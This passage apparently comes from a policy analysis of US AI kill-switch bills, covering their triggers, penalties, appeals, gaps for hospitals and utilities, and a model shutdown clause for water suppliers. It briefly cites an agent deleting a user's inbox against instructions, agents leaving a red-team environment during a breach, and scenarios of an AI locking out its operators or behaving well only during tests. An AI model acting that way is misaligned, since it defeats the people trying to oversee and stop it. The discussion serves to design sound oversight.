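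The Next Web calls this a high bar "at least on paper", which is true of the first item, but the last has no minimum harm. Read literally, the last item could include the agent that began emptying Summer Yue's inbox against instructions, if it was running on a large enough model. The Secretary can use the power only after finding that an incident has already happened, so an order to prevent the first 10 deaths would have to rely on one of the other items.

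After an order, the company must preserve the model and its records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The Secretary must then verify compliance through an audit, inspection or other evidence, and report to Congress. A kill switch needs proof that it took effect, and this verification is a strong version of that proof.

The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

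Defying an order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. A company that barely meets the revenue condition takes in about $1.4 million a day from its AI, less than either maximum fine. A company that takes in $60 billion a year, or about $164 million a day, might find it cheaper to pay the $20 million than to shut down. The government could still ask a court to intervene.

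Another clause excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery. A company whose switch fails during an emergency could therefore pay nothing if it fixes the defect in time, though the same grace period is sensible for a late form.

### How well the bill fits the incidents behind it

Rep. Ted Lieu's office presented the bill in a press release as a response to two events, the breach of Hugging Face and the government's suspension of Anthropic's models, though neither is a clear match for the bill's text.

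The bill excludes incidents during red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make an AI misbehave. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside such a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The government could reply that the bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, which the agents had left, and that one of the models was already on sale. A court might accept this, but the question should be settled before an emergency. The draft on Lieu's website has a print date of 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the breach, which may explain why the bill fits the incident poorly.

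In Anthropic's case, the Commerce Department acted in June after a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around one model's safeguards, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A flaw that lets people misuse a model is not clearly a covered incident, because the AI may be doing just what its user asks. Even with the bill in force, the government might still have had to use export law.

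### Where the other bills stand

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States, but would let the company decide whether to use it. On 16 September 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul objected and proposed a committee to study the risks instead. Kennedy refused, arguing that another study would cause more delay.

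Members of both parties had told the Associated Press the day before that no AI bill was likely to move soon (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). At the end of November, the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, when unfinished bills lapse. If it does lapse, Lieu will be well placed to reintroduce it, because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post.

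Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, could limit what states do in the meantime. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as outside audits and incident reporting. A November summary from one of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, describes a version that would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal one, but Broadband Breakfast reports that no new bill text had followed. Either version might still allow a state rule for water companies, because the rule would regulate the AI's user, not its developer.

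| Text | Who is covered | What must stop | Hardware required? | Who may order a stop | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Suppliers of high-risk AI | The AI, in a safe state | No | The person overseeing the AI | Suppliers must report serious incidents |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Makers of most machinery | The machine | An emergency-stop device, usually a button | Anyone at the machine | None for each stop |
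| Montana's 2025 law | Operators of infrastructure that AI controls | Nothing specified | No | Nobody specified | None |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developers of the most expensive models | Training, and all copies the developer controls | No | The developer | Yearly outside audits of compliance |
| AI Kill Switch Act (in committee) | The largest AI companies | The model, or one customer's access | No | The company, or the Secretary of Homeland Security after an incident | Audit, report to Congress and appeal |
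| AI Emergency Button Act (blocked) | Sellers of advanced models | The model | Unclear from Kennedy's description | The company | Unclear from Kennedy's description |

### Would the American bills reach a hospital, bank or utility?

The AI Kill Switch Act would rarely cover an organisation that uses AI in its own work. The next table applies the bill's three conditions to typical systems.

| System | Over $100 million of computing? | Offered to outside customers? | $500 million in revenue from it? | Covered? |
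|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's own trading agent, built on a leading model | Yes | No | Possibly | No |
| Bank's agent for its customers, built on a leading model | Yes | Yes | Only at a very large bank | Rarely |
| Insulin pump's dosing algorithm | No | Yes | Possibly | No |
| Hospital's ordering agent, built on a leading model | Yes | No | No | No |
| Utility's pump controller, built on a small model | No | No | No | No |

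An order to the developer of a leading model could still cut off the banks and hospitals that use it, but they would have no duty to install their own switches. As Kennedy describes it, the Emergency Button Act also puts the duty on the company selling the model.

The Secretary could in theory extend the duty to hospitals by updating the definitions. That would be a poor approach, because the bill's conditions concern a model's size and revenue, and its list of stops doesn't cover keeping a patient's insulin flowing. A law for these sectors should start from what the AI controls.

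### The case for making switches compulsory

Companies have some reason to install switches without a law. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, supports the House bill and argues in its press release that developers who can shut down their agents will win customers. If he is right, many companies will install switches voluntarily, which weakens the case for a mandate.

The market works less well when the people at risk are not the customers. Suppose a gate at a pumping station costs a utility $2,000 a year, including installation and maintenance, and reduces the yearly chance of a serious flood by 0.2 percentage points. A flood would cost the utility $300,000 and its neighbours another $2 million. The gate isn't worth buying for the utility alone, because it saves the utility an average of only $600 a year, but it saves the utility and its neighbours a combined $4,600 a year.

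Making the utility pay for all the damage would have the same effect as a mandate, while leaving the utility free to find a cheaper solution. But lawsuits come after the flood, and a small company may not have $2 million. Money is also poor compensation for a death. A mandate is therefore easiest to justify where an AI could seriously injure people who had no say in its use, and harder to justify for a trading agent that can lose only its owner's money.

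### Objections and replies

An opinion article in CyberScoop argues that the AI Kill Switch Act would build a point of failure into banking, power and water systems that depend on AI agents. Shutdowns can cause collateral damage. In June the government restricted only foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's models, but the company cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. However, the episode also shows that the point of failure already exists, because any developer that hosts its own model can switch it off. A law could reduce the damage by requiring hospitals and utilities to keep a fallback, but the House bill only requires the Secretary to consider disruption to infrastructure and transfers to backup systems when writing the rules.

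A government could also abuse the power, for example by shutting down a company that had criticised it. Kennedy would avoid this by leaving the decision with the company, but the company may lose millions of dollars for every hour its model is off. The House bill's safeguards are better than nothing, especially the report to Congress. They would be stronger if the loss-of-control item required some minimum harm and if each order expired after a few days unless a judge extended it.

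The due process objection is that a company could lose its main product before it gets a hearing. American courts have long let governments act first in an emergency if a fair hearing follows. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court allowed the city to seize food it considered rotten before holding a hearing. The House bill follows this pattern, but its rule that the Secretary's silence counts as a refusal is hard to defend. The bill also gives no appeal to a hospital that loses the service.

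Having no rules may be worse for due process. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises an argument by Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, that the June order showed the government has enormous power over advanced AI and no coherent standard for using it. A statute with a defined trigger and a right of appeal would be an improvement if it replaced the improvised powers instead of adding to them. The AI Kill Switch Act, however, does not limit the use of export law.

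Paul objected to Kennedy's bill partly because it might impose design rules on software that doesn't need them, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis. Software that only advises shouldn't need one, because the doctor can ignore its advice. That reasoning doesn't apply to an agent that sends the prescription to the pharmacy without a doctor's approval. A law can separate the two by covering only AI that has the authority to act.

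Open-weight models are the hardest problem for any law aimed at developers. Their developers publish the files needed to run them, so anyone can make a copy that an order to the developer won't stop. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), an August interview republished by his office, Rep. Ted Lieu said the bill was urgent because of hacks by closed-weight models, whose developers keep the files. The House bill could reach a large company that hosts an open model, but not a criminal who runs one on rented chips. A cutoff at the equipment works regardless of who developed the model, but it doesn't stop a copy from attacking somebody else.

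### Prescribing hardware or testing the result

A legislator could require every AI-controlled pump to have a relay, or require the pump to reach a safe state within a set time and let the utility decide how. Each rule allows a bad design that the other would prohibit.

| Design at a pumping station | Rule that requires a relay | Rule that sets a time and safe state | Time, safe state and independence |
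|---|---|---|---|
| Relay, but no fallback controller | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Software setting that the AI could change, with a fallback | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Relay with a fallback | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The relay rule is easy to enforce because an inspector can open the cabinet and check for the relay. But it would let a utility install a switch that cuts off a town's water when used, and it would become outdated if engineers found something better. The results rule avoids both problems, but a timed test cannot show whether an AI could have blocked the stop, particularly if the AI cooperates during tests.

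The best rule therefore sets a time limit and a safe state, and adds the independence test described earlier, in which a human tester with all of the AI's access tries to defeat the switch. Such a rule doesn't mention relays, but at present a simple physical circuit is usually the easiest way to pass. The Washington Examiner article against kill switches opens with a scenario in which an AI changes the passwords on its servers and locks out the people trying to stop it. That scenario is a good argument for requiring independence, because a developer could satisfy the House bill with software that relies on those same passwords.

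A rule that specifies results takes more skill to enforce and does not guarantee quick progress. Congress defined positive train control by the accidents the system had to prevent, and the railroads still took 12 years to implement it.

### A model clause for water utilities

The following clause is for public water suppliers, because a single legislature can regulate them and the necessary equipment is already on sale.

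1. This section applies to a supplier that lets an AI system change a pump, valve or chemical dose without a person approving each change.
2. The supplier must be able to end the AI system's control even if the AI system, and every account and network it can use, is working against the stop.
3. For each site, the supplier must calculate the shortest time in which a wrong command could cause flooding, unsafe water or loss of supply. The site must reach a safe state within half that time, counted from the wrong command.
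4. In the safe state, the site must be able to supply safe water for at least 48 hours without the AI system.
5. Any worker at the site may stop the AI system. Two authorised people must approve its restart.
6. The supplier must test the stop every year, on a date the regulator chooses, with the AI system in control. An independent tester must try to defeat it.
7. While the stop is out of service, the AI system may only give advice.
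8. Nobody may punish a worker for stopping the AI system in good faith.

The third paragraph is the most important. In the earlier example of a tank that exceeds its limit after 60 seconds, the automatic trip took 28 seconds and would comply, but the operator's button took 57 and would not. Paragraph 7 lets the utility keep supplying water while it repairs the switch, but gives it an incentive to finish quickly.

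The clause has several gaps. It does not define "AI system", and a broad definition could cover an ordinary level control, which would then need its own fallback. The supplier calculates the time to harm and may overestimate it, so the regulator needs engineers who can check the figure. The time limit does not cover slow damage, such as pump wear, or harm through other channels, such as email.

The clause also does not address funding. Small suppliers might need grants or several years to comply, and some would sensibly switch to using AI only for advice. The clause does not stop a developer from withdrawing its model without warning, although a site that meets the 48-hour requirement would have time to respond.

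A legislature would also have to name the agency that enforces the clause. In March 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cybersecurity in their routine inspections of water systems, relying on a new interpretation of existing law. Three states sued, a federal appeals court suspended the policy, and the agency withdrew it that October. A regulator that tried to require AI cutoffs without clear authority from Congress could expect the same challenge.
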